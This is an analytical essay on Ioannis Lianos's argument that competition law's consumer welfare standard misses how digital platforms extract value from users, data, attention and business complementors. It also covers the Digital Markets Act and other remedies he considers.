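# Ioannis Lianos on value extraction, competition law and the concentration of AI

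## Lianos's case against judging competition by consumer welfare

Ioannis Lianos is a professor at University College London who works on competition law (antitrust, in American usage), the law against cartels, abuses of market power and harmful mergers. He argues that the authorities who enforce this law look too narrowly at prices and output. He says they therefore miss how digital platforms, such as search engines and app stores, take value that users, workers and business partners helped to create, even when the platforms charge consumers nothing.

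Lianos has taught competition law and also enforced it, becoming president of the Hellenic Competition Commission, the Greek authority, in August 2019. His term ended in December 2023 according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the British court he joined in 2024, and in January 2024 according to the European University Institute's *Ioannis Lianos*. While president, he was part of the Greek delegation that negotiated the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that imposes fixed duties on the largest platforms.

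His fullest statement of the case is *Value extraction and institutions in digital capitalism* (2023), a long article in the journal European Law Open. It went online on 14 April 2023 but belongs to the fourth issue of the 2022 volume. The issue's editorial, *The transformative law of political economy in Europe* (Beckers, Eller and Kjaer, 2023), cites it by that volume. Lianos still headed the Greek authority at the time, and he wrote that the views were personal and did not commit it. He discusses the DMA, which he had a hand in, with some approval.

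Lianos argues that competition law has not kept up with four changes in the economy. Financial markets reward firms for profits they have yet to make. Firms gain from the activity of people who are not their employees. Platforms organise large groups of businesses that depend on them. Attention and predicted behaviour are now traded. Beckers and colleagues identify a fifth strand in the article, which is that the law itself, by acting or failing to act, let platforms take the largest share of the gains.

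### Efficiency and distribution

The consumer welfare standard judges business conduct by its effect on consumers, mainly through price, output and quality. Economists measure much of that effect as consumer surplus. Someone who would have paid 10 euros for a book and gets it for 7 has a surplus of 3; a bookseller whose costs were 5 has a surplus of 2. The total is 5, and an arrangement is efficient in this sense if it makes the total as large as possible. Economists in this tradition treat the split between buyer and seller as a question of distribution, which they leave to politics and the tax system.

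Kaldor-Hicks efficiency goes furthest in separating efficiency from distribution. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Suppose a merger saves two firms 100 million euros and costs their customers 80 million in higher prices. The merger is efficient by this test because the shareholders could repay the customers and keep 20 million, even though they won't. Lianos objects that this method ignores real distributive effects, and that the social policies meant to help the losers come as an afterthought.

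Lianos uses "consumer welfare" in slightly different senses here. In one passage he describes a strict American reading as limited to efficiency and consumer surplus, and in a footnote he says Americans often equate the term with total welfare. An authority that looked only at consumers would block that merger, whatever the shareholders gained, while one that added up both sides' surplus would allow it. His complaint that shareholders' gains can outweigh consumers' losses therefore applies only to the total-welfare version. His larger complaint applies to both, because neither calculation changes if a supplier's share of the proceeds shrinks while prices and output stay the same.

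Lianos also concedes that the European standard is broader than the American one. European authorities consider variety, quality, innovation and sustainability, and they give more weight to consumers' losses than a simple Kaldor-Hicks sum would. In the same issue, Brook's article *In search of a European economic imaginary of competition* finds no single accepted idea of competition in fifty years of the European Commission's annual reports. Lianos's criticism therefore applies more to American practice than to European law, where an authority can already object to a loss of quality even if the price stays the same, although the injured party in the European analysis is still normally a consumer.

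Lianos writes from within law and political economy, a school of legal thought that starts from power, distribution and democracy rather than economic efficiency. In its best-known manifesto, *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020), Britton-Purdy, Grewal and colleagues argue that from the 1970s American lawyers divided their subject in two. These lawyers asked about efficiency in fields that concerned "the market", such as contract, property and antitrust, while in constitutional law they asked about equality and coercion but left out economic power. As a result, the manifesto argues, nobody studied how wealth and political power reinforce each other.

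Britton-Purdy and colleagues argue against efficiency as a moral goal with the example of a loaf of bread. If wealth is measured by what people are willing to pay, then taking the bread from a starving poor man and giving it to a slightly hungry rich man increases wealth, because the rich man would pay more. They admit that few scholars now defend efficiency as ethics, but say lawyers still fall back on it because money is the easiest common measure of costs and benefits. They argue that this has led to antitrust law that allows big mergers but stops Uber drivers from acting together.

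*The Law and Political Economy Project*, a critical analysis published by the Mercatus Center, describes the school as an ideological movement as well as an intellectual one, strongest at elite law schools. Lianos's own version is more about how to understand markets than about what courts should do. In a later paper, *Minding Competition in Complex Adaptive Social Systems* (2024), he faults the economic approach for an "asocial and abstract conception of markets" and proposes a sociological one.

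### What value is, and who gets it

Lianos needs an account of value to argue that platforms take it from others, and he compares several. In the labour theory, which he traces through Ricardo and Marx, a commodity's value is proportional to the labour time needed to make it. In the tradition of the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, value arises in present exchange. A thing is worth what buyers will pay, and each worker or machine ideally earns what it adds to output. Lianos thinks the labour theory overlooks the value people create merely by using a service, and that theories of present exchange don't account for a firm whose worth lies in the future.

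Lianos draws on John R. Commons, an American institutional economist, to account for the future. In 1934 Commons used the word "futurity" for valuing a business by its expected profits. To account for things without a price, Lianos uses the management scholar Christos Pitelis's 2009 definition of value as "perceived worthiness" to someone who encounters a thing or can use it. By this definition, reliability inside an organisation has value even if nobody could buy or sell it.

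Futurity explains a share price, while Pitelis's definition broadens what counts as value and therefore who can claim to have contributed to it. But value that depends on each person's perception is hard to add up, and without a total nobody can calculate a contributor's share, which Lianos's charge against the platforms seems to require.

An example shows how his terms differ. A farmer grows grain at a cost of 40, and the only mill in the valley grinds it at a cost of 20, which includes a normal return for the miller. The flour sells for 100.

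| Term | Meaning | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Value creation | Producing something people or organisations find worthwhile | Flour worth 100, a joint gain of 40 after costs |
| Value capture | Securing a share of the value created | The miller charges 55 and gains 35; the farmer gains 5 |
| Rent | Income from controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in supply | The miller's 35 |
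| Value extraction | Capturing value that others helped to create without adequately rewarding them | The miller's gain, if 5 is too little for the farmer |

The farmer still does slightly better by growing grain than by stopping, so the valley gets the same flour at the same price. An official who checked prices and output would find nothing wrong. The example illustrates both Lianos's case and its weak point, because the first three rows can be filled in by arithmetic, while the fourth depends on a view of what the farmer deserved.

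Lianos gives no single strict definition of extraction. In his conclusions he writes that some have captured less than the "fair reward" for their contribution, and he leaves the measure of fairness to "some theory of justice". Elsewhere he uses the word neutrally, as in "value creation/extraction", and writes that various members of a business network may "extract and/or capture" value, which would make the farmer an extractor too. His use of "rent" also varies. He speaks of monopoly rents, innovation rents and relational rents, though a temporary reward for an invention differs from a charge people must pay because they have no alternative. He uses "surplus value" sometimes for Marx's surplus and sometimes for the joint gain of a whole group of firms. In one place he describes workers' wages as paid out of surplus value, whereas for Marx it is what remains after wages.

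None of this refutes the argument, but whenever Lianos says that platforms extract value, readers should ask whether he has shown that the platforms' share is unjust or only that it is large.

### Shareholder value and the price of a bottleneck

Lianos begins the financial part of his argument in the 1970s, when institutional investors and the threat of takeover started pushing managers to put shareholders above everyone else. Drawing on the economist William Lazonick, he writes that companies that had retained and reinvested their profits began instead to cut labour costs and distribute the proceeds. One way they did this was through buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares. Buybacks reduce the number of shares, creating what Lianos calls an artificial scarcity, so each remaining share carries a claim on a larger part of future profit. Managers whose pay depends on the share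 price benefit.

He then links shareholder value to the consumer welfare standard, which rose in the same decades. In his view, the two fit together because managers pursue profit for shareholders, and competition is supposed to pass some of the benefit to consumers through lower prices. Neither is meant to serve workers, suppliers or local communities, who may gain only indirectly.

Investors value a company by its expected profits, and Lianos argues that for a platform those profits depend on an expected scarcity. They come from its control of a bottleneck, a resource or access point that others need and cannot readily replace. His examples are operating systems, search engines, app stores and the cloud. A firm therefore has reason to compete for the bottleneck first and for profit afterwards, so any price rise would come only after that first contest has been decided.

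The steps in his argument do not fit together quite as well as he suggests. A firm under pressure for quick returns tends to hand cash to shareholders, while a firm valued for its distant profits benefits from keeping its cash. Apple spent hundreds of billions of dollars on buybacks in the 2010s. Amazon, his other example, paid no dividend and bought back no shares between 2017 and 2021, and its market value nearly tripled. In *Competition Law, Big Tech and Financialisation* (2021), Lianos and McLean argue that finance played a prominent and overlooked part in the platforms' rise, and they examine the companies' governance to see how far shareholder value shapes their business models. They also point out that share ownership is heavily skewed, so ownership of the platforms affects who gains from their power.

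Lianos writes that current cash flow did not justify platform valuations. He cites the market values of Apple, which rose from $860.8 billion in 2017 to $2.9 trillion in 2021, and Amazon, which rose from $563.5 billion to $1.6 trillion over the same period. He also mentions talk in the press in 2017 that technology firms were "madly overvalued".

Profit is only a rough stand-in for cash flow, especially at Amazon, which spent heavily on growth, but the companies' annual accounts give a fair idea. Amazon earned about 3 billion dollars in 2017, so investors were paying some 186 times its yearly profit. In 2024 it earned about 59 billion, and the 2017 price was less than ten times that. Apple earned about 48 billion in 2017 and 94 billion in 2024. Its 2017 price was only 18 times that year's profit, which is unremarkable for a large company. The 2021 prices were much higher, at roughly 27 times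 Amazon's 2024 profit and 31 times Apple's.

So investors in 2017 were not irrational. Lianos's narrower point, that they were paying for the companies' future prospects, fits Amazon well but Apple poorly. It also departs less from orthodox economics than he implies, since standard finance values any asset by its expected income.

More than half of Amazon's operating profit in 2024 came from cloud computing, which is on Lianos's list of bottlenecks. A defender of Amazon would say that the company pioneered this business and competes in it with Microsoft and Google. Both accounts would lead us to expect rising profits. Choosing between them requires knowing how easily customers could leave, which share prices don't show.

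### Rules and silences

Lianos does not regard any of this as the natural outcome of technology. He follows the legal institutionalists, who hold that law helps to constitute markets because without property rights, enforceable contracts and liability rules there would be nothing to trade and no means of trading it. Britton-Purdy and colleagues trace the idea to the American legal realists of the early twentieth century, who replied to defenders of the free market that every bargain rests on coercion the law has already distributed. In *Law and Political Economy in Europe*, Kampourakis also draws on the realists to argue against the view that markets are natural and neutral.

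Lianos adds that gaps in the law matter as much as its rules, because the stronger party's terms of service fill them. He gives the example of personal data, which platforms could gather without a proper property regime because users had consented to standard terms. Freelance work is affected by both a rule and a gap. Employees may bargain collectively over wages, but self-employed couriers count as businesses under EU competition law, so they risk breaking the ban on cartels if they agree on a minimum fee. Labour law, written for employees, largely doesn't cover them. Lianos notes that recent European reforms have eased the problem without removing it.

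He calls such silence an active choice by the state. This is convincing as an account of effects, because leaving a field unregulated helps some people and hurts others, just as a statute would. To explain motives, the argument would also need evidence that lawmakers foresaw the result. Lianos is more careful on this point, writing only that a conscious choice "may" explain the platforms' position. The argument also doesn't settle whose interests should prevail, because if no neutral starting point exists, neither the farmer in the valley nor the miller can appeal to one.

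### The defence of the standard

Defenders of consumer welfare have a good case, much of it practical. A company's lawyers can reasonably estimate whether a merger will raise prices, but not whether officials will think the resulting division of income fair. A narrow test also limits how officials can use their power and gives a losing party something definite to dispute on appeal.

The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that legal rules should aim at efficiency and leave redistribution to the income tax. Taxing high earners discourages some work. Taking the same money from them through a legal rule discourages the same work, since people care about what they keep, and also distorts the activity the rule governs. Herbert Hovenkamp, an American antitrust scholar, asked in Competition Policy International's *CPI Antitrust Chronicle October 2017* why antitrust should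 be used to distribute wealth when "far more explicit statutory tools" exist. One could also object that a platform's business partners are not always poor, and that moving money from Apple's shareholders to those of a large games publisher does little for equality.

Lianos responds to these arguments in *Competition Law as a Form of Social Regulation* (2020), where he identifies the separation of efficiency from distributive justice as the main obstacle to bringing fairness into competition law. He sorts the defence of this separation into three claims: that intervention needs measurable concepts of welfare, that other institutions deal with inequality better, and that pursuing equality harms efficiency.

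On measurement, Lianos replies that the consumer welfare standard is less exact than it looks. Many digital services have network effects, so they become more useful as more people join. Perfect competition among many small firms therefore cannot be the ideal, and an authority has no obvious benchmark for calling a profit abnormal. Lianos and McLean suggest using agent-based modelling, which simulates many interacting people and firms on a computer, to help assess who gains and who loses. This could improve the estimates, but a court would still need another way to decide how unequal a division must be before it is unlawful.

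Lianos answers the argument that redistribution should be left to the tax system by saying that competition law is already a form of social regulation. The rules on property, contract and competition determine who receives income before tax, so lawyers affect distribution even when they don't consider it. Britton-Purdy and colleagues add that compensating transfers are hard to achieve in practice. Both points are fair, but the failure of parliaments to redistribute is not evidence that competition authorities would do it well.

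Lianos's argument is strongest on the supposed trade-off. He argues that if a dominant firm leaves its partners too little, they lose the means and the motive to invest in research, and everyone is eventually poorer. For example, if the miller takes 35 out of every 40, the farmer will not buy a better plough. An orthodox economist could accept this and still judge competition by efficiency, provided the lost investment could be shown.

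In the hard cases, where fairness and efficiency actually conflict, Lianos refers authorities to the "social contract" of each jurisdiction, with competition as the guiding value. He does not explain how a judge would determine the terms of that contract, or how a company could know them before it acted.

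## Value taken from users' activity, data and attention

Lianos is also concerned with people who are paid nothing and would hardly think of themselves as suppliers, such as an airline passenger checking in from home or someone looking up a recipe. He calls this heteromation, a term Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use in their 2017 book to mean drawing economic value from people's unpaid or poorly paid activity through computer systems.

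Heteromation shifts a task from one person to another, usually a customer, and provides a machine to do it on, whereas automation has the machine do the task itself. Unlike someone in an ordinary job, this person gets little or no pay and often doesn't mean to be working. Lianos extends the idea to "heteromated use", where a company gains merely because somebody uses its product. This weakens the complaint, because someone who only uses a product has usually given up less than someone who works.

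### Four examples

Passengers who check in online do work that airline employees used to do at a desk. The airline saves the wages, and Lianos treats the passengers' labour as uncompensated. But passengers also avoid a queue, and if airlines compete hard on their route, part of the saving should reach them through lower fares. Ryanair has charged 55 euros to passengers who check in at the airport, so those who check in online are, in a sense, compensated by avoiding the fee.

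People who upload videos to YouTube supply what viewers come for. Lianos would call an uploader an entrepreneur if YouTube pays them and a heteromated worker if it doesn't. YouTube gives members of its partner programme 55 per cent of the advertising revenue from their ordinary videos. Since 2020, its terms have also let it run advertisements on videos by uploaders outside the programme and keep the revenue. Those uploaders still get free hosting and a possible audience, which may be all they wanted.

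In online player-versus-player games, the players entertain each other, so a platform without players would be worthless. The platform charges for access and also makes money from data on how people play. Lianos writes that it captures this surplus "entirely", but that can be true only of the money from the data, because the players enjoy the matches and presumably wouldn't pay for them otherwise.

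Search is the hard case for the claim that platforms extract value from their users. Google records a user's queries and clicks, partly to improve its results, and sells advertisers predictions based on them. Lianos says the platform captures nearly all of the value this creates. But the user got her answer, and she has not uploaded anything or done work that an employee used to do. If Google extracts value from her, then almost every free service on the internet does the same to its users.

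### Whether a free service is fair payment

The economist David Evans, whom Lianos cites, argues that what users get from free services is worth more than the time they give up. Lianos points out that one more search costs Google almost nothing, but that search can still be worth a great deal to the user.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure that worth in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They asked large samples of Americans to choose between keeping a type of service and giving it up for a stated sum. They varied the sum from person to person to estimate the amount at which half would accept. In 2017 that amount was 17,530 dollars for a year without search engines and 322 dollars for a year without social media. Those choices were hypothetical, but in a separate test on Facebook the researchers carried out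 the choices of about one participant in 200. The median user in that test wanted roughly 48 dollars to leave Facebook for a month.

The search figure is for losing every search engine. Somebody who lost only Google could use Bing and would probably ask for much less. The social media figures have another problem, because part of what people demand for quitting is compensation for being left out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that college students wanted 59 dollars on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while their friends stayed, but would have paid 28 dollars for everyone, themselves included, to leave.

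The relevance of these numbers depends on what extraction means. If it means taking something without payment, it doesn't describe what happens to search users, because they receive a service they value highly. If it means paying less than a fair share, the numbers don't help much, because people would also demand a lot of money to go without tap water, yet few would conclude that the water company deserves whatever they would have paid.

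Extraction could also mean taking more than the service needs to keep running, which is close to the definition of rent. The test is then the company's profit rather than the user's benefit. In 2024, Google's services division, which includes search and YouTube, made an operating profit of about 121 billion dollars on revenue of 305 billion. Some of that profit rewards past risks and pays for new ones, but Google would very likely keep its search engine running for much less. In this last sense, Lianos's charge looks fairly strong.

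### The missing market for data

A fair payment for users' data is hard to determine because users and platforms have never bargained over a price. Economides and Lianos (2020), in *Antitrust and Restrictions on Privacy in the Digital Economy*, treat the zero price as a market failure and explain it with a small model. The model uses three values for each user: how much she values search, how much she values her privacy, and how much her data are worth to Google. Google currently requires users to provide their data in order to search. A user accepts if she values search more than her privacy, and Google pays her nothing.

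The model compares this with two imaginary arrangements in which she can search without giving up her data. In one, several companies bid for the data, so the price rises to the data's full value, and competition keeps search free. In the other, Google is the only buyer and knows her well enough to offer exactly what her privacy is worth to her. The table uses three of the paper's imaginary users, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo. The last three columns give the user's gain first and Google's second, and the last column assumes that search stays free.

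| User | Worth of search to user | Cost of lost privacy | Worth of data to Google | Data required | Several buyers | One buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Cleo | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

In Ana's case the total is always 4 and only the split changes. The requirement harms Ben and Cleo more. Ben stays away from a service he would like to use, although Google would be willing to pay him enough for his data. Cleo hands over data that Google values less than she values her privacy.

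Economides and Lianos say they use traditional antitrust methods. Every loss in the table falls on a consumer, so an authority that treated data as a kind of price could act on these losses under the consumer welfare standard. The standard may therefore cover more of this form of extraction than Lianos suggests elsewhere.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model ignores the cost of building and running a search engine. With several buyers, Google earns nothing from search or data, which no company could sustain for long. Economides and Lianos also conclude that users would hardly be better off if Google remained the only buyer. But by their equations, Ana's gain would still double as long as search stayed free, and the improvement would disappear if Google charged her 1 for searching.

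As evidence that market power matters, they cite the legal scholar Dina Srinivasan's account of Facebook's history. In 2007 hundreds of social networks competed, partly on privacy. Facebook let users keep their information from advertisers, and it withdrew a tracking product called Beacon after users objected. Later, when its rivals were gone, it tracked users anyway. This fits the idea that a dominant platform can take more data from users in exchange for its service, although people's habits and the technology also changed over those years.

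In *Restrictions on Privacy and Exploitation in the Digital Economy* (2019), Economides and Lianos had already included "exploitative requirement contracts" and behavioural manipulation among the ways platforms exploit users' privacy. Their first remedy is to bar companies from using data unless the user agrees, which they call "opt-out", though most people would call it opt-in. They accept that this isn't enough, because a dominant platform can refuse to serve anyone who doesn't agree. They also consider making platforms offer a paid version without data collection, or pay users whose data are especially valuable.

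Meta has since tried something like the paid version, offering Europeans Facebook and Instagram without advertisements from November 2023 for 9.99 euros a month or more. In April 2025 the European Commission found that this arrangement broke the DMA because Meta gave users no equivalent free service that combined less of their data.

### Prediction and attention

Lianos warns that focusing on who controls data can mean missing "the real competitive game". Google and Facebook use data to predict what somebody will do, and they sell that prediction together with a moment of the person's attention.

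Google earns more from the same search page when it predicts more accurately which advertisements users will click. In a simplified auction, one shoe shop offers Google 2 euros per click and another offers 1 euro. If Google predicts that one user in 100 will click the first shop's advertisement and three in 100 will click the second's, it expects to earn 2 cents each time it shows the first and 3 cents each time it shows the second, so it shows the second.

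The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff calls the raw material for this "behavioural surplus", meaning data about people's behaviour beyond what a company uses to improve its service. This surplus is hard to separate from other data in practice, because a company can use the same record of clicks to improve search results and to target advertisements. Lianos also follows Zuboff in describing a future in which companies trade in "human consciousness", but he relies almost entirely on her book for this. Estimates of what targeting is worth today vary widely. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found in 2020 that advertisements shown to Americans who had refused behavioural targeting fetched 52 per cent less. Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2019 that tracking cookies raised a publisher's revenue by only about 4 per cent.

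Economists call it rent-seeking when someone works to get a larger share of wealth instead of adding to it. A company can do this with data by collecting more than its service needs and keeping the records from its rivals. It can then predict behaviour better than they can, and advertisers with no equally good alternative pay more than the predictions cost to produce. This excess is the rent. Google's payment to Apple of about 20 billion dollars in 2022, largely to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, looks like an example because much of the money secured that position and the queries that came with it.

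Golia (2025), in *Taxing data as an instrument of economic digital constitutionalism*, argues that the law helps those who collect data by leaving raw information free for anyone to take and then protecting the resulting collection through trade secrecy. He also calls the data economy primarily a rentier economy. That seems too sweeping, because a prediction that helps someone find the right shoes creates some value.

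Attention is scarcer than data because two companies can hold copies of the same record, but a person looking at one screen is not looking at another. In *Algorithmic attention rents*, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato theorize that a growing platform becomes better able to take rents from users, suppliers and advertisers because its algorithms control what users see.

Lianos adds that the process reinforces itself. He argues that free content attracts attention but also overloads people, so their attention span shrinks and advertisers pay more for the attention that remains. Much of his evidence comes from a 2015 report for marketers by Microsoft Canada, a company that sells advertising. He repeats the report's best-known claim, that the average human attention span fell from 12 seconds in 2000 to 8 in 2012, shorter than a goldfish's. Microsoft took the figures from a website called Statistic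 Brain, and when the BBC tried to trace them in 2017, it found no research behind them.

Better studies show a change in habits, but not a decline in people's ability to concentrate. The psychologist Gloria Mark, who observed people at their computers, found that they stayed on one screen for about two and a half minutes in 2004 and about 47 seconds in more recent studies. Denise Andrzejewski, Elisabeth Zeilinger and Jakob Pietschnig (2024) pooled results from more than 21,000 people who took the same concentration test between 1990 and 2021, and found that adults had improved moderately. Lianos also cites Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), who found that a popular Twitter hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Their study is sound, but it measures how quickly public discussion moves between topics rather than how well individuals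 concentrate.

Lianos's claim that platforms make attention scarcer by damaging people's ability to concentrate is poorly supported. He doesn't really need it to argue that attention is scarce, because a day has only 24 hours and companies would compete for people's time even if everyone concentrated perfectly.

### Owning data or taxing it

Lianos blames the missing market partly on the lack of a property regime for personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people move their data to another company or have it erased, but does not entitle them to income from it or let them use it as collateral. One proposal he considers would give search users a property claim to the data they generate, or treat their searching as labour that Google must pay for. Poorer people could then borrow against their data.

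The collateral would not be worth much. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $50 for each person using its apps, before costs. Economides and Lianos also admit that it is hard to work out how much one person's data add to a service that learns from everybody's.

Lianos himself objects that the exchange would remain unequal, especially if platforms faced little competition and users could not easily switch. In the table, ownership gives Ana something to sell, but a single buyer would pay her 1 for data worth 3. Lianos adds that people who prioritize helping the worst off might accept the unequal exchange, while people who value equality for its own sake would not.

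A tax avoids the bargaining because the state sets the rate. European Law Open, which had published Lianos's article, also published a symposium on the subject. In that symposium, Parsons (2025), *Defining the goal of a data tax*, describes a tax on companies based on the volume of data they collect in a country. She argues that income tax misses much of the value of data because the ability to predict behaviour has value before it earns any money, and that money may be earned years later and in another country.

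Parsons then says that a tax can either discourage harmful data collection, as a pollution tax discourages pollution, or raise revenue. A tax meant to discourage collection should be high enough to make companies collect less, which shrinks the tax base, while a tax meant to raise revenue should leave them collecting enough to bring in money. She thinks it would be very hard to design one tax that does both well.

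Golia wants to pursue both aims anyway. He proposes a royalty like those that governments charge for extracting oil, with an exemption for small users of data and rates that rise with volume. He accepts that the aims may conflict but says there is little evidence that the tax base would shrink. Companies might start charging for services that are now free, and would then owe more income tax. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that they could not easily pass a royalty on to consumers.

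Both designs measure data by volume, which is a poor guide to its value. An hour of video takes up far more space than a year of someone's searches, but an advertiser can probably learn less from it.

Several countries, including France at 3 per cent, already tax the revenue of large digital companies instead. Cipollini (2025), in *The U.S. Paradox in Responding to Digital Services Taxes*, describes these taxes as highly contentious, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response. Golia hopes that a royalty would provoke less retaliation because tax treaties already allow for royalties.

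He opposes paying the proceeds to individuals as a "data dividend" because each person's share would be hard to calculate, much of the data is not personal, and he thinks elected governments should decide how to spend the money. According to the abstract of *Human rights and taxation in the digital economy*, another contribution to the symposium, the overall effect depends on how the money is spent, for example on whether the tax funds a universal basic income or cheaper public goods. Either could return some of the value to the public, but Ben would still have to hand over his data or do without the search engine.

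## Power inside digital ecosystems and the remedies Lianos considers

Many of those who help create a platform's value are businesses, such as app developers and hotels. They invest their own money in products that make the platform more useful, then have to share the proceeds with it. Lianos argues that competition law neglects the contest over these proceeds because it examines markets one at a time, while the contest takes place inside digital ecosystems.

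### Ecosystems, markets and supply chains

In competition law, a market is a set of products that customers regard as substitutes, such as two brands of games console. An ecosystem is a group of firms and users whose products and activities are worth more together than apart, such as a console maker and the independent studios that write games for it. Suppose a player would pay 100 for a console with no games, nothing for a game with no console, and 160 for both. The extra 60 comes from the combination, so neither company can claim to have created all of it.

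An ecosystem's orchestrator is the firm that sets its rules, and its complementors are the independent firms whose products add value to the orchestrator's own. In *Ecosystem Competition*, slides for a talk in Washington, Lianos (2026) uses Sony's PlayStation to distinguish three kinds of rivalry. PlayStation competes with Microsoft's Xbox. Two similar PlayStation games compete for the same players. Sony and a game studio also compete over how much of the players' money each keeps, which Lianos calls vertical competition.

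Lianos distinguishes ecosystems from supply chains partly by saying that an ecosystem is worth more than the sum of its parts. This doesn't distinguish them very well, since a car is also worth more than its components. His better point is that a supply chain has a lead firm, while an ecosystem can be looser, with several firms competing to dominate it. One could add that a car maker orders its tyres, whereas a game studio often has to pay for a game's development before anyone has agreed to buy it.

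In its 2022 judgment on Google's Android system, the EU's General Court said that assessing a firm's power in a digital ecosystem may require "multi-level or multi-directional examination". The European Commission suggests in its 2024 notice on market definition that some ecosystems be treated like a product and its aftermarket, as with a printer and its ink. Lianos would go further and let an authority skip market definition if it can show power or harmful effects directly.

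### Where an orchestrator's power comes from

Lianos names three sources of a firm's ability to capture value. The first is weak competition at its own level, which lets it charge customers more and leave its partners less. The second is control of a bottleneck, such as the only app store on a phone. The third is the power to design the ecosystem. A firm with this power that requires every app to use its payment system may set the division of revenue for years without negotiating with anyone.

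Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski (2022), in *A Coat of Many Colours*, argue that the usual concept of market power is too narrow because economic power now extends beyond price and output in a single market. Three of the kinds they distinguish matter most here:

- Bottleneck power is the ability to shut others out of something they need.
- Panopticon power comes from a position that lets a firm gather valuable information about the others. An app store's owner can see which apps sell well and then copy them.
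- Architectural power is influence over how an industry fits together, including its technical standards and legal rules.

In the 2026 slides, Lianos marks bottleneck power as having a metric or model and the other two as having none. But he directed the preparation of a 2021 Hellenic Competition Commission report on computational methods that has a section headed "A metric of panopticon power". Perhaps he means that no metric has been generally accepted. An authority can sometimes act without a metric. The European Commission did not have to measure Amazon's panopticon power to get the company's promise, in December 2022, to stop using independent sellers' private data to compete with them.

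### A fee rise that leaves the price alone

Suppose an app sells for 10 and costs its developer 4 per copy, nearly all of it for programming already done. If the platform doubles its fee from 1.5 to 3, the developer's margin falls from 4.5 to 3.

The price could easily stay at 10. With a percentage fee, the developer keeps 85 per cent of revenue before the change and 70 per cent after it. If an extra copy costs almost nothing to supply, the same price maximises revenue in both cases, so the developer has no reason to change it.

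If the developer needs 3.5 per copy to pay for the next version, that version will not appear. A conventional authority can object, because lost innovation harms consumers. If 2.5 is enough, the next version appears on time and at the same price, and the platform has gained 1.5 at the developer's expense. An authority could object to that only if its test considered distribution.

The two cases are hard to tell apart because the developer will say it needs 3.5, the platform will say 2.5, and an outsider can't easily check. A large store has thousands of developers with different needs, so a general fee rise would probably stop some new versions and only make other developers poorer. The conventional approach may therefore cover more of these cases than Lianos's criticism suggests, provided the authority can find evidence of the missing apps. The platform could answer that it will spend the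 extra money improving the store.

### Ordinary bargaining or unfair capture

Businesses bargain over margins all the time, and Lianos accepts that suppressing vertical competition is to some extent a "normal" part of a market economy. On the traditional view, legal intervention is unnecessary as long as ecosystems compete with one another, because a platform that treats developers badly will lose them to a rival. Economists also call the developer's loss a pecuniary externality, meaning that it occurs only through prices and is matched by someone else's gain, so it doesn't count in a test of efficiency.

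Lianos replies that rivalry between ecosystems is often too weak to protect anyone. Even free entry may change little because of network effects. A developer who dislikes the terms on iPhones can write for Android instead, but will then lose iPhone customers. Lianos also repeats that partners left with too little money cannot afford research.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that competition will solve the problem, but an authority couldn't use it to decide whether the developer's fair share is 3 or 4.5. On that question, Lianos points in a footnote to equality of opportunity and luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of bad luck.

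Equality of opportunity is at least something an authority can check. If the platform sells a competing app that pays no fee, the independent developer has a disadvantage of 3 on every copy sold. The authority can object to that disadvantage without deciding what anyone deserves. But if the platform sells no apps of its own and charges every developer 3, they all have the same opportunity, and the principle gives the authority little basis for judging the size of the fee.

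### Eight options

Lianos's toolkit approach combines competition law with other kinds of regulation. In *Mind The (Institutional) Gap*, Lianos (2022) says the right mix depends on each country's institutions. His longer article discusses eight options.

| Option | What it would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-style regulation | Control a platform's fees, output or treatment of others | The DMA, which covers conduct |
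| Rules on unequal bargaining power | Ban unfair terms imposed on weaker businesses | The EU's Data Act, in application since September 2025 |
| Transparency rules | Make platforms explain their terms and rankings | A 2019 EU regulation that the Commission proposed to repeal in November 2025 |
| Risk regulation | Reduce dangers before they cause harm | The EU's AI Act |
| Property rights in data | Let users own the data they generate | No general EU law |
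| Data as a natural resource | Let the state hold the nation's data in trust | India's draft e-commerce policy of 2019 |
| Countervailing power | Let weaker parties bargain together | EU guidelines on the self-employed, 2022 |
| Polycentric competition law | Take account of privacy, sustainability and other values | Germany's Facebook decision of 2019 |

Lianos suggests that the risks covered by the AI Act could include risks to competition. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will now start only in December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

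Rate regulation would deal with the app fee most directly. A regulator could let the platform recover its costs plus a fair return, or it could cap the fee at, say, 1.5. It could also make platforms pay users for their data and attention. Lianos doubts this would work. Many of the platforms are American, so he thinks European control of their earnings might be overreach. A regulator that wanted users to be paid would also have to rebut the argument that free services already reward them enough.

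Lianos also has doubts about comparing platforms with utilities. An electricity company sells units of power, but a platform's output might be searches, matches or data, and society may not want more of all three. Independent complementors also create much of a platform's value. A regulator could limit output, for example by capping the number of advertisements on a search page, but would still have to work out a proper rate of return. Governments could auction the right to run a platform, but the platform's boundaries keep changing, and the existing owner would have such an advantage that the auction would become a renegotiation with that owner.

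### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA avoids most of these calculations by regulating conduct. It forbids gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers, and it requires them to let users remove pre-installed apps and install other app stores. Lianos finds the rules similar to competition law, except that the Commission doesn't have to prove a company's market position or the effects of its conduct in each case. The company also can't defend itself by showing that its conduct was efficient.

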